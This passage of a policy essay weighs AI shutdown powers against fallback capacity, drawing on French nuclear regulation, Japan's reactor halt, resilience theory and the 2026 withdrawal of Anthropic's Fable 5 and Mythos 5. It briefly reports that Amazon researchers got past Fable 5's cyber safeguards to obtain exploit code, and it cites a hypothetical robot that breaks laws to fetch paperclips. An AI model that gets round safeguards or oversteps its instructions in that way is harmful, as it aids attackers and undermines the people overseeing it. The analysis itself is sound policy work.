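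Spare capacity planned for independent breakdowns will not cover a defect that many reactors share. It is sized to replace the few reactors likely to be out at once. When a shared defect is found, the regulator may want to stop many reactors in the same week, and the remaining ones cannot fill the gap because they may have the defect too.

The regulator therefore asked for spare margin in the electricity system. In 2013 its president, Pierre-Franck Chevet, warned that a generic defect could lead it to demand the simultaneous shutdown of several reactors. He called this situation plausible and said the system needed margins to cope with it, according to Enerzine, a French energy news site. ASN (2014) lists a formal opinion dated 16 May 2013, the regulator's contribution to a national debate on energy policy. Chevet's successor, Bernard Doroszczuk, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the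 regulator had argued for margins in this opinion and had raised the matter informally since the mid-2000s.

Doroszczuk's sworn testimony, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 29* (2023), describes two such defects. In the winter of 2016–17, the regulator required checks on twelve reactors over three months because excess carbon in some steam generators created a risk of sudden rupture. In late 2021, stress corrosion, a form of cracking in metal under mechanical strain, was discovered in auxiliary safety circuits. Doroszczuk said no earlier event had been on this scale and that the problem could have affected the whole fleet. EDF shut down reactors to inspect and repair them, and in July 2022 the regulator issued its position on the company's strategy for doing so.

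The regulator had wanted spare capacity for just this kind of event, and in 2023 Doroszczuk still considered the issue highly topical. His testimony shows that people responsible for stopping dangerous equipment thought about fallback capacity as part of their job. It is weaker evidence on whether spare capacity changes what they do. Stronger evidence would be a case in which a regulator ordered a shutdown that it would have postponed without spare capacity.

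The French arrangement also has a weakness that AI regulation could easily repeat. The regulator could order reactors to stop, but Doroszczuk stressed that it had no say in energy policy, so it could only urge the government to provide spare capacity. An AI regulator might likewise be able to withdraw a diagnostic model from every hospital without being able to make the hospitals employ enough radiologists.

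Electricity is also an easier case because power from a gas plant or a neighbouring country works just as well for customers as nuclear power. A clerk takes longer than a model to settle a claim and may reach a different result. Organisations that use AI will therefore have more trouble finding a full substitute, which makes it more important to decide what minimum they need.

### The cost of idle capacity

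The obvious objection is that this capacity is expensive and mostly unused. The insurer would pay its extra clerks every year for a suspension that might never come, and a manager who cut them would look prudent as long as nothing went wrong.

The main reply is that the same capacity helps in ordinary outages. A clerk who can settle claims during a safety suspension can also settle them when the supplier's servers fail or a cable breaks. British financial regulators already take this approach. Shelby explains that their resilience rules require firms to keep important services within tolerance through severe but plausible disruptions, whatever the cause. Gruetzemacher makes a similar point about national preparations, noting that food reserves are useful after many kinds of catastrophe.

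Ordinary outages can determine whether a fallback is worth its cost, as another invented example shows. Suppose a fallback costs 12 a year to maintain. Once every five years the organisation gets a safety warning with a 20% chance of being right, and each time the fallback saves it 40. That averages 8 a year, which is less than the fallback costs. But suppose there are also two ordinary outages a year, each costing 5 without the fallback and 1 with it. The fallback then saves another 8 a year, and the total of 16 is more than it costs.

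The insurer's 25 clerks could spend normal days settling 500 randomly chosen claims by hand. This would keep them in practice, and comparing their decisions with the model's would help the insurer notice a fault. During a suspension, they would stop working on the sample and turn to the urgent claims. Their wages would still be a real cost, but the money would pay for a safety check as well as fallback capacity.

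The reply is weaker where fallbacks built for ordinary outages would not help during a suspension. The cheapest protection against a server failure is often a second copy of the same model, which would have the same safety problem. An organisation can therefore spend a lot on reliability and still be unable to work without the model.

Ordinary outages may also be much shorter than suspensions. Perez recounts that Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 and did not restore it worldwide until 1 July. A firm that had prepared for an afternoon's outage might have coped by asking staff to work late, but it could hardly ask that of them for nearly three weeks.

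## Whether preparedness replaces precaution or supports it

If the insurer could trace every customer its model had wrongly refused and pay them within days, it might not need to suspend the model while engineers looked for the fault. People who would replace shutdown powers with resilience apply this reasoning to whole societies. They doubt that authorities can tell in advance which systems are dangerous, and would rather build the capacity to cope with whatever goes wrong. Others think a society needs both, because preparation makes precaution feasible.

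### Anticipation and resilience

In *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, a chapter of his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared two strategies for dealing with danger. Anticipation means trying to avoid hazards that people suspect but have not yet encountered. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear, and to learn from them. A ban on certain drugs is an example of anticipation, while an inventive drug industry that can develop treatments for new diseases is a form of resilience.

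Wildavsky usually preferred resilience because the future is so uncertain. A government that bans ten suspect drugs may find that nine were harmless, and it still has no treatment for a disease nobody foresaw. Precaution can also make people poorer, leaving them less able to recover from disasters of any kind. *Risks in the Modern World*, a summary of his ideas from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, lists greater wealth as one element of resilience.

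Even so, Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. He thought prevention was better than resilience only under "rather strict conditions": people must know what the danger is, when it will come, how to prevent it and how much prevention is enough, and then they must act on that knowledge.

A flaw found in a working system comes much closer to meeting these conditions than an imagined hazard does. Suppose the insurer's auditors confirm that its model refuses valid claims from customers over 80. They know what is wrong, that it is happening now and that switching the model off will stop it, and they can estimate the harm from a sample of past decisions. But an insurer without clerks is likely to fail to act on that knowledge, so a fallback helps to meet Wildavsky's conditions for anticipation. His argument is stronger against banning a model because it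 might one day deceive its operators, since nobody knows when that would happen or how much prevention it would take.

A government can use both precaution and preparedness for the same hazard. Lodge (2009), writing on how governments manage risk, describes natural disasters as requiring decisions about both. A town has to decide how high to build its flood wall and how to deal with a flood that comes over the top.

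### Resilience in AI policy

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make resilience central to their advice on AI. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They want governments to prepare for harm, for example by building early-warning systems, requiring accident reports and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. Most of these measures would be useful whether or not AI turns out to be as dangerous as some people fear.

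Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with "nonproliferation", which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI through measures such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They think such limits are impractical because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of building models keeps falling. They also think the limits are brittle. One leak defeats a policy that relies on keeping a model secret, and if only a few firms are allowed to supply models, a weakness in one model affects many applications, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through machines that all ran Windows.

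Narayanan and Kapoor would also object to the rule that compares p with C/H. They argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. If one expert puts p at 0.1% and another at 10%, a 2% threshold cannot settle their disagreement.

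This objection has less force against the insurer, which can count errors in the model's past decisions. A fallback also lets the insurer use a rougher estimate, since it only has to judge whether p is above 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish uncertainty that further observation can resolve from uncertainty about how the future will unfold. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled the question. A suspected flaw in a model is often similar, since it is either there or not and investigators can find out which. A cheap suspension protects customers while they investigate.

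In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to restrictions on who may have AI, and they rely on suspension in their own argument. They imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and so ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Such behaviour, they write, "would lead to immediate shutdown and redesign". Shutdown is reassuring only if the robot's owner can manage without it. Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer to leave control with the people closest to a system's use. A bank switching off its own model fits this preference much better than a regulator ordering every bank to do so.

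In a second essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes warranted. They ask for a stronger justification when a government acts before there is clear evidence of harm, burdens firms that did not directly cause the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They also want the government to consider less restrictive alternatives first. By these tests, suspending a model after finding a flaw in it needs much less justification than banning its release.

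### Thierer's objections to federal shutdown powers

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, opposes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the federal government order AI companies to shut down their models. His comments appear in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, published in July 2026, the week after the bill was introduced.

Thierer thinks it "very unlikely" that officials could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to treat the legal requirement as the most they need to do, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". Third, he objects that American law does not govern Chinese systems, so the bill might hold back US developers without stopping the AI that threatens them. Finally, he fears that a government could abuse a power to switch off a technology people use to communicate.

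The objection about foreign systems supports investing in resilience. A hospital needs defences against a cyberattack wherever the attacker's model runs, and a US shutdown order may not reach that model. But those defences would not help with a fault in the hospital's own diagnostic model. The hospital also needs someone who can switch that model off and staff who can work without it.

Fallback capacity could increase the danger that governments abuse the power to shut down AI systems, although Thierer does not make this point. The disruption a shutdown causes helps deter governments from ordering one for bad reasons. If everyone could manage without AI for a month, an official who wanted to silence a chatbot would meet less resistance. Courts, time limits and a duty to publish reasons would be better safeguards than leaving hospitals without a fallback, because they could restrain officials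 without putting patients at risk.

Thierer's objections are predictions, and the article offers little evidence for them. The Reason writer compares AI with drones, blaming years of approvals and paperwork for America's lack of a commercial drone industry while China came to dominate the market. Thierer adds that delivering blood by drone, as people do in parts of Africa, is illegal in America. The comparison may be a reasonable warning about requiring permission before anyone uses a technology, but it is much less relevant to a power to suspend a system after someone finds a fault.

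### Deaths after Japan halted its reactors

Better evidence that stopping can do harm comes from Japan. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors, which had supplied about 30% of its electricity. By May 2012 none was running. Power companies made up most of the shortfall by importing more fossil fuel and restarting old coal, gas and oil plants. This fallback made the halt possible, but it was expensive, and household electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions.

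Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, used monthly data from 21 large cities between 2007 and 2014 to estimate how many people died because of the higher electricity prices. Prices generally rose more in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power, the increases came at different times, and the government regulated the prices. This let them separate the effect of price from changes that affected all of Japan at once.

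They found that a 10% rise in the price of electricity was followed two months later by a fall of about 3% in household electricity use. They also found that each extra hour below freezing raised a city's monthly death rate by 0.028%, compared with an hour at 15–19°C, and that a 10% price rise added about 0.01% to the effect of each freezing hour. Most Japanese homes use electric heating, so the likely explanation is that people heated their homes less.

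From these results, Neidell and colleagues calculated that higher prices caused 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities from 2011 to 2014. The cities hold 28% of Japan's population, and scaling up to the whole country gave more than 4,500 deaths. For comparison, they cite a projection of 130 deaths from radiation and a count of 1,232 from the evacuation.

The claim that the price rises killed more people than the accident depends on the national figure, because 1,280 is slightly less than the accident's total of 1,362. The national figure is based on the assumption that the rest of Japan had the same weather and responded similarly to prices. This is a strong assumption, since Sapporo had about 2,000 freezing hours a year, compared with 43 in Tokyo.

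In *Energy Saving May Kill*, He and Tanaka (2023) attribute only 10–30% of the fall in electricity use to prices, and think government campaigns to save electricity had more effect. Officials had set regional reduction targets, as high as 15% in Tokyo, and asked households to set air conditioners no lower than 28°C. By comparing regions with different targets, He and Tanaka estimated that the campaigns caused nearly 7,710 early deaths a year, particularly on very hot days. Neidell and colleagues found no significant effect of prices in hot weather, and suggest this is because the campaigns did more than prices to reduce summer electricity use. Their method was designed to exclude the effect of the campaigns, so the two studies mostly measure different effects of the same shortage.

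The comparison with deaths from the accident is a more serious problem, because the shutdown could not have prevented an accident that had already happened. To judge whether the shutdown was worthwhile, we would have to compare the deaths it caused with those a future accident might have caused, multiplied by the probability of such an accident. Neidell and colleagues do not estimate this, and they acknowledge that a meltdown can be catastrophic. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, an earlier version of their paper, included the comparison with accident deaths in its abstract, but the 2022 revision keeps it only in the main text.

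The studies therefore give good reason to think that stopping a dangerous technology can kill people, including people far from the original danger, but they do not show that Japan was wrong to stop. The quality of the fallback also seems to matter. Hokkaido and Shikoku had economies of similar size, and each got more than 40% of its electricity from nuclear power before the accident. Hokkaido's prices rose more, which Neidell and colleagues attribute to its greater use of oil, an expensive replacement. Two regions are too few to prove much, but if the halt caused deaths by making electricity expensive and scarce, a cheaper and larger reserve should have prevented some of them. According to the news site Context, researchers drew a similar lesson from He and Tanaka's findings and called for investment in renewable energy now.

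### How authority and fallback work together

Suppose the insurer again sees a 5% chance of a flaw that would cost it £500 million. Leaving the model on then has an expected loss of £25 million. Suspending it costs £50 million without a fallback, or £10 million with one. The table gives the insurer's expected loss in each case, in millions of pounds, before the cost of the fallback.

| | No authority to suspend | Authority to suspend |
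|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 25 | 25 |
| Fallback | 25 | 10 |

If the insurer has authority to switch off the model but no fallback, it leaves the model on, because switching it off would cost 50 to avoid an expected loss of 25. If it has clerks but nobody may switch off the model, the clerks prevent none of this harm. With both, the loss falls from 25 to 10. Neither achieves any of this gain of 15 alone, so authority and fallback are complements, and each is worth more when the insurer has the other.

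Fallback capacity depends more on shutdown powers than the reverse. If the flaw is 20% likely, shutdown powers are useful even without a fallback, because suspending the model does less expected harm than leaving it on. But however likely the flaw is, a fallback cannot prevent harm from it if nobody is allowed to use the fallback in place of the model. The fallback would help only in ordinary outages. This counts against replacing shutdown powers with fallback capacity.

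Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that restrictions and adaptation complement each other in AI policy more broadly. Restrictions limit what AI can do or who can use it, while adaptation reduces the harm once a capability has spread. Adaptation can work at three points. If criminals use AI to write emails that trick staff into revealing passwords, a company can make staff addresses harder to find, train staff to recognise the emails, or limit the damage after a break-in. One of the paper's examples of limiting damage is backup power for hospitals.

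Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a "crucial complement" to restrictions, mainly because restrictions will miss some dangers and also block good uses. That is a reason to have both, but it does not show that either makes the other more effective. Their recommendation of staged release comes closer to showing this, because releasing a model gradually gives society more time to adapt. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly say that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare. In both cases, the restriction helps preparation only if people use the extra time.

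Gruetzemacher argues the reverse, that preparation makes it possible to use a restriction. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) likewise argues that national AI strategy should include both resilience and risk management. To plan on this basis, governments would need to know how much disruption their people can bear. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring society's resilience to inform AI risk management. With such measurements, a government could estimate C before an emergency.

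### Competition for money and attention

Governments have limited money and attention, so precaution and preparedness may compete even if they work well together. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nonproliferation draws attention away from defences at the places where harm would occur. In their second essay, they add that an executive can restrict AI companies on its own authority, while resilience requires lawmakers to provide funds and many agencies to cooperate. A government may therefore choose restriction because it is easier, and never pay for the hospital staff or spare equipment that would make the restriction bearable.

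This is a serious problem for a national government but a smaller one for the insurer. Giving a manager written authority to switch off the model costs very little, so removing it would free almost no money for the clerks' wages. Monitoring does cost money, and the insurer may have to choose between hiring another auditor and another clerk. Spending everything on clerks would still be a mistake, because clerks can't help with a fault that nobody notices.

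Climate finance pays for both reducing emissions and adapting to a warmer world. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of it goes to adaptation. This shows that governments can fund both, but not whether either gets enough money.

### Whether fallbacks encourage riskier deployment

A manager who knows that clerks can take over may approve a model she would otherwise have rejected. Taking more risks in response to protection is called risk compensation, and it could cancel the benefit of the fallback.

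In the example, authority and fallback together save £15 million. Suppose the insurer's confidence in its clerks leads it to test models less, and this adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a flaw that nobody notices in time. The extra expected harm is 3% of £500 million, or £15 million, which cancels the saving. If the fallback costs £5 million, an increase of 2 points is enough to cancel what remains.

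The expected loss depends heavily on whether anyone notices the extra flaws in time. If the insurer catches them before they do harm, each one costs it about £10 million for a suspension instead of £500 million, so three more percentage points would add only £300,000 to its expected loss. Riskier deployment is much more dangerous when the insurer also relaxes its testing and monitoring.

The best-known evidence on risk compensation comes from cars. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, so that it saved no lives overall. Later research on seat-belt laws has generally found that they reduce deaths overall, so riskier driving does not seem to cancel all of the benefit. There are two reasons to be less confident that fallback capacity makes AI safer overall. First, a careless driver may die in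 the crash, but a manager who approves a bad claims model will probably not be one of the customers whose claims are refused. Second, a fallback only helps if someone decides to use it, whereas a seat belt works without the driver having to notice anything.

For AI, the argument rests more on incentives than on measured behaviour. Thierer makes a related prediction of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies stop improving once they meet a legal standard, but it concerns mandatory shutdown powers rather than fallbacks. Bernardi and colleagues hope that adaptation will let people use AI more widely, since society could then get a capability's benefits with less harm. More deployment is therefore not always a mistake. If a hospital starts using a helpful diagnostic model because its radiologists can take over when the model fails, patients may be better off.

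An organisation can reduce the danger by holding models to the standard it would use if it had no fallback. The insurer would then require the same tests before deployment whether it employed 20 clerks or 100. A regulator could likewise refuse to accept a continuity plan as a substitute for safety tests. Managers would still be tempted to relax the standard, but they would have to break a rule to do it.

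### Tools that resilience needs

Sometimes an AI system suspected of being unsafe also helps protect against other dangers. A bank may use an AI model to find weaknesses in its software before criminals do. If the bank suspends the model, the weaknesses remain while criminals keep using their own models. Suppose this adds £15 million of expected harm to the £10 million cost of suspension, for a total of £25 million. If the expected loss from leaving the model on is also £25 million, the bank no longer has a reason to suspend it, even with the fallback.

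Restrictions on development can have a similar effect. Bernardi and colleagues point out that removing knowledge of virology from a model might hinder terrorists but could also hinder scientists who study diseases. Kapoor and Narayanan cite older programs that could automatically find software flaws on a scale no person could match, yet were freely available and became standard tools for defenders. They also admit that attackers had the advantage for a time on the early internet, when teenagers could bring down major websites. Wide access eventually helped defenders but did not prevent the harm in the meantime.

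The effect of a restriction depends on how long it lasts and how many systems it covers. If a developer gives a new model to hospitals and software companies a few months before everyone else, they can repair their systems first. A ban lasting years may leave them without the tool when a foreign competitor releases something similar. If a government suspended the whole class of systems, a bank would have no competing model to switch to.

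Wildavsky also worried that too much precaution would deprive organisations of experience in coping with adversity, without which he thought they could hardly become resilient. An insurer that has never had a failure may not know how to handle one. But suspension can provide some of that experience. Each time the insurer switches the model off for a suspected fault, even if the alarm turns out to be false, the clerks have to do the work and managers learn whether their plan is realistic.

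### When preparation makes suspension unnecessary

So far, preparation has meant reducing C, the loss from suspending the system, which makes suspension easier to justify. Preparation can also weaken the case for suspension by reducing H, the harm the flaw does if the system stays on.

The insurer could build a fast appeals service that finds wrongly refused customers and pays them before they fall into debt. If this cut the harm a real flaw would cause from £500 million to £300 million, the expected loss from leaving the model on would be £15 million. Suspending it at a cost of £10 million would still be worthwhile, but would save only £5 million. If the service cut the harm to £150 million, the expected loss would be £7.5 million, and the insurer should leave the model running, with preparation replacing precaution as people who favour resilience hope.

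The disagreement is partly about which kind of preparation people have in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly describe measures that limit the damage AI can do, such as better cyber defences. Gruetzemacher distinguishes resilience that keeps the worst AI incidents recoverable from resilience that lets society survive its own containment measures. The first makes suspension less necessary, and the second makes it easier. A single measure can do both, as when the clerks who stand ready to take over also check a sample of the model's claims.

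An organisation can rely on the first kind only if it can undo the harm. The insurer can pay a late claim with compensation if it finds out who was affected. A hospital can repeat a scan that its model misread, but by then the patient's cancer may have spread too far to treat.

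## What interruptions of AI services have cost

The insurer's suspension costs, £10 million with clerks and £50 million without, are invented. Real figures would have to come from occasions when people lost an AI service they were already using, such as the withdrawal that the US government forced on Anthropic in June 2026, Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023 and a growing number of ordinary outages.

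### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that might help a cyberattacker.

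Within two days, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon told the administration on Thursday evening, and at least five other companies contacted officials. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1pm and gave the company 90 minutes to remove both models.

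The 90-minute deadline was given by telephone, before any written order, though some reports, including one by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, describe it as the time Anthropic had to comply with the export-control directive. The directive reached the company at 5:21pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users lost Fable 5 by about 10pm. Accounts also differ on what came first. Digital Today, citing Politico, reports that the administration had asked Anthropic to remove the models voluntarily within 24 hours and that Anthropic refused. In either version, customers had a few hours' warning at most.

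The directive barred only foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for all users.

This suspension might have been smaller if the supplier had prepared better. The research firm Forrester argues in *Total Recall* that Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had been able to identify them. The cloud companies that resell the model and the businesses that use it would also have needed to be able to identify Americans, which Forrester considers much harder to arrange.

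Anthropic's other models stayed available. GitHub (2026), whose Copilot programming assistant offers a choice of models, told customers that they had lost access to Fable 5 but could still use Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Most customers could therefore fall back on the Anthropic model they had been using a week earlier.

### Whether the danger justified the withdrawal

The government's reasons are hard to assess because it did not publish the directive, and the letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern. An administration official told Axios that Mythos had set a new standard for capability, and that companies should go through the administration before releasing anything at that level so that it could make sure the government's own defences were ready. Another person familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said that the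 government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access itself. Officials also accused the company of failing to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. Amazon's researchers had used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same weaknesses, and every model it tested could write the exploit. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who also thought the government's response was out of proportion. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent legal process. It warned that if every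 company had to withdraw a model over one narrow bypass, new releases would essentially stop.

In terms of the decision rule, Anthropic was arguing that suspension would prevent very little harm, because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Its tests support this for the tasks in Amazon's report. However, Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and the tests do not rule out that someone could extend the method to more dangerous tasks. The government's position depends on that possibility, or on evidence it has not released.

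### The staged return

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, about 18 days after users lost it.

Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic admits that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, so customers got back a slightly less useful model when the suspension ended.

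The loss of Mythos 5 may have done a different kind of harm, because its users were protecting other people's systems. According to Perez, Anthropic's defensive programme had roughly fifty partner organisations in early April. They went without their strongest tool for at least two weeks, some for longer. Nobody has published an estimate of how many software weaknesses they would have found and fixed in that time, so the harm could be anywhere from trivial to serious.

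### What customers did without Fable 5

Developers found automated work frozen halfway through, and companies hurried to switch to competitors, including cheaper Chinese models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). To promote Fable 5, Anthropic had publicised an early test in which the payments company Stripe used the model to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken its engineers more than two months. A firm halfway through such a project on 12 June could have been in real trouble, though the test is weak evidence about ordinary use.

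NDTV interviewed Indian executives about the withdrawal. Ashish Tandon, who runs the security company Indusface, called it "an operational shock, not a policy abstraction". Chandrakant Agrawal of AppSquadz said that entire business processes could fail when a company loses a model it has redesigned its work around. Neither gave a figure for lost sales or delayed work. Agrawal was also describing companies that depend on a model, and few customers could have become that dependent in three days.

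The best-known figure for the loss is $12 million an hour, from Garry Tan, who heads the start-up investor Y Combinator. Traders Union's *Fable ban estimated to cost $12M per hour in lost productivity* lists his assumptions: 5 million developers who cost $90 an hour each, 17.8% of their work going through Fable 5, and a 15% gain in productivity on that work. Multiplying these gives the result:

5,000,000 × $90 × 0.178 × 0.15 ≈ $12 million

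This is a rough calculation that doesn't use measurements of any developer's output. It assumes that all 5 million developers are working in the same hour and that they lose the whole 15% gain when Fable 5 disappears. If they switched to Opus 4.8 and kept two-thirds of the gain, the loss would be $4 million.

Pricing lost programming time at developers' wages may also overstate the loss. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers, found that AI tools greatly increased the number of changes they made to code but increased the amount of finished software much less. If many of the extra changes never reach a product, losing two weeks of them costs less than the wage-based estimate.

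### Traffic to other models

Companies that pass requests from many customers to many different models can at least count where the requests went. Vercel, which runs one such gateway, found that in Fable 5's first four days, the model received 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share of customers' spending fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, but the share had also been around 61% in April, so the fall could be ordinary variation. Total spending rose by 27% from May to June, so spending on Anthropic's models still grew by about 19%, even though Fable 5 was unavailable for more than half of June. Without the withdrawal, it might have grown faster.

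A second gateway, OpenRouter, publishes its traffic figures. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, used them to argue that Anthropic had lost customers to GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. The table uses the article's weekly figures, with traffic in trillions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The last column adds the shares of DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax, Tencent and Z.ai.

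| Week of June 2026 | Total traffic | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's traffic | Five Chinese companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 (before Fable 5) | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 | 66.8% |
| 9–15 (release and withdrawal) | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 | 67.6% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 | 67.2% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 | 65.8% |

Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points after the withdrawal, but its traffic fell by only about 5% and was still about a fifth higher than before Fable 5 came out. The most likely explanation is that most customers went back to Anthropic's older models or had never left them.

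The figures also show little evidence of a rush to Chinese models. Z.ai's share rose to 6.7%, but the five Chinese companies' combined share fell slightly between the start and end of June. GLM-5.2 seems to have taken traffic largely from other Chinese models, and it might have done so anyway, since it was new and cheap. Fortune (2026) reported on 16 June that Chinese companies had supplied the four most-used models on OpenRouter the week before.

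These data have serious limits. The weekly shares are only approximate, because the article puts Z.ai's share at zero in early June while its own daily figures show an older Z.ai model handling nearly 2% of traffic. Gateway users have also already chosen a tool that makes switching easy. A bank that had built one model into its payment system would have found switching harder and would not appear in the figures. Above all, the traffic data show that customers found another model to answer their requests, but not whether the answers were as good or how much work they lost while switching.

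Forrester thought substantial harm to businesses was unlikely, because most had not yet built Fable 5 into their products. That is a judgement, but it fits the traffic data better than Tan's estimate does. It also implies that the episode is a poor guide to the cost of withdrawing an established model. Losing Fable 5 after three days was close to reversing an upgrade, the cheapest level of suspension. It could have cost firms much more to lose Opus 4.8, which they had arranged their work around for months.

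### Ookla's count of disruption days

Ordinary outages happen far more often than withdrawals. Ookla runs Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services. Ookla analysed US reports from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026 for four AI applications (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot) and two cloud services. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) gives the main results.

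Ookla counted "high-signal disruption days", on which a service received more than ten times its own median number of daily reports over the whole period. The four AI applications had six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Each application is counted separately, so the 51 days were about 14% of a possible 360 (four applications over 90 days).

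Claude accounts for 39 of the 51 disruption days, probably partly because of how Ookla defines the measure. Claude received almost no reports in early 2025 because few people were using it. Those months made up about two-fifths of the period and lowered Claude's median. As the number of users grew, a fault of the same size produced more reports and passed the threshold more easily. The other three applications had 12 disruption days in the first quarter of 2026, compared with at most six a year earlier, a much smaller increase than the overall rise from six to 51.

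A service that regularly gets many complaints also needs a much larger failure to register a disruption day. A service with a median of 2,000 reports a day needs more than 20,000, while one with a median of 50 needs more than 500. ChatGPT had the largest single spike, with 67,567 reports on 2 December 2025 according to nocode.tech, yet it had only two disruption days in the first quarter of 2026. Its median daily reports fell from 2,157 in April 2025 to 1,166 in April 2026, which suggests that it became more reliable while the combined count for the four applications was rising.

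None of these figures measures losses. A student who cannot open a chatbot for five minutes and a lawyer who misses a deadline each add one report. Someone who switches to another model may add none, and neither does a company's software when its automated requests fail at night. A day with ten times the usual number of reports may therefore have caused a hundred times the usual losses, or hardly more than usual.

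Suppliers' own records at least show how long services were down. According to Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026), Anthropic reported that the Claude interface used by other companies' software was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026. That amounts to roughly 20 hours of disruption, which the institute considers substandard for business software. Customers kept buying the service, so most could presumably bear interruptions of that length. An impact tolerance of a few hours is fairly common, but the same customers may not be able to bear a suspension of several weeks.

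### When several services fail together

A customer who loses one model can often turn to another supplier, but sometimes several suppliers fail at once. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok had overlapping outages. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, points out that having several suppliers is little help when they fail together.

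Notebookcheck reports, from the companies' own records, that Anthropic's main incident lasted from 13:26 to 16:16 UTC and affected most of its leading models, and that OpenAI's lasted from 14:58 to 16:55. Customers who relied on the two companies to back each other up therefore had trouble with both for only 78 minutes. Google reported no outage of Gemini, although some of its users complained.

Two cloud outages in October 2025 show how a shared cause can interrupt several AI services at once, since competing AI companies can rent computers from the same provider. Ookla found that failures at Amazon's cloud service on 20 October and Microsoft's on 29 October were quickly noticeable to people using AI applications, because the applications depended on those clouds.

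There are few reports of serious harm from such outages. In a notice about simultaneous problems at Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, the University of Iowa said it had not so far seen any direct effect on people at the university. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026) recorded no reported injuries or other significant harms after a Claude outage in July 2026. This is weak evidence that the outages did little damage, because the university wrote its notice while the outage was ongoing, and the OECD's incident monitor classifies what people report, which may not include a delayed project or a lost customer.

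### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Economists can measure the effects of an interruption more carefully when it affects one country but not its neighbours. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from the start of April 2023 until late that month. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. They compared the change in Italians' activity after the ban with the change in other countries over the same days, so that anything affecting all of them, such as the approach of Easter, would largely cancel out.

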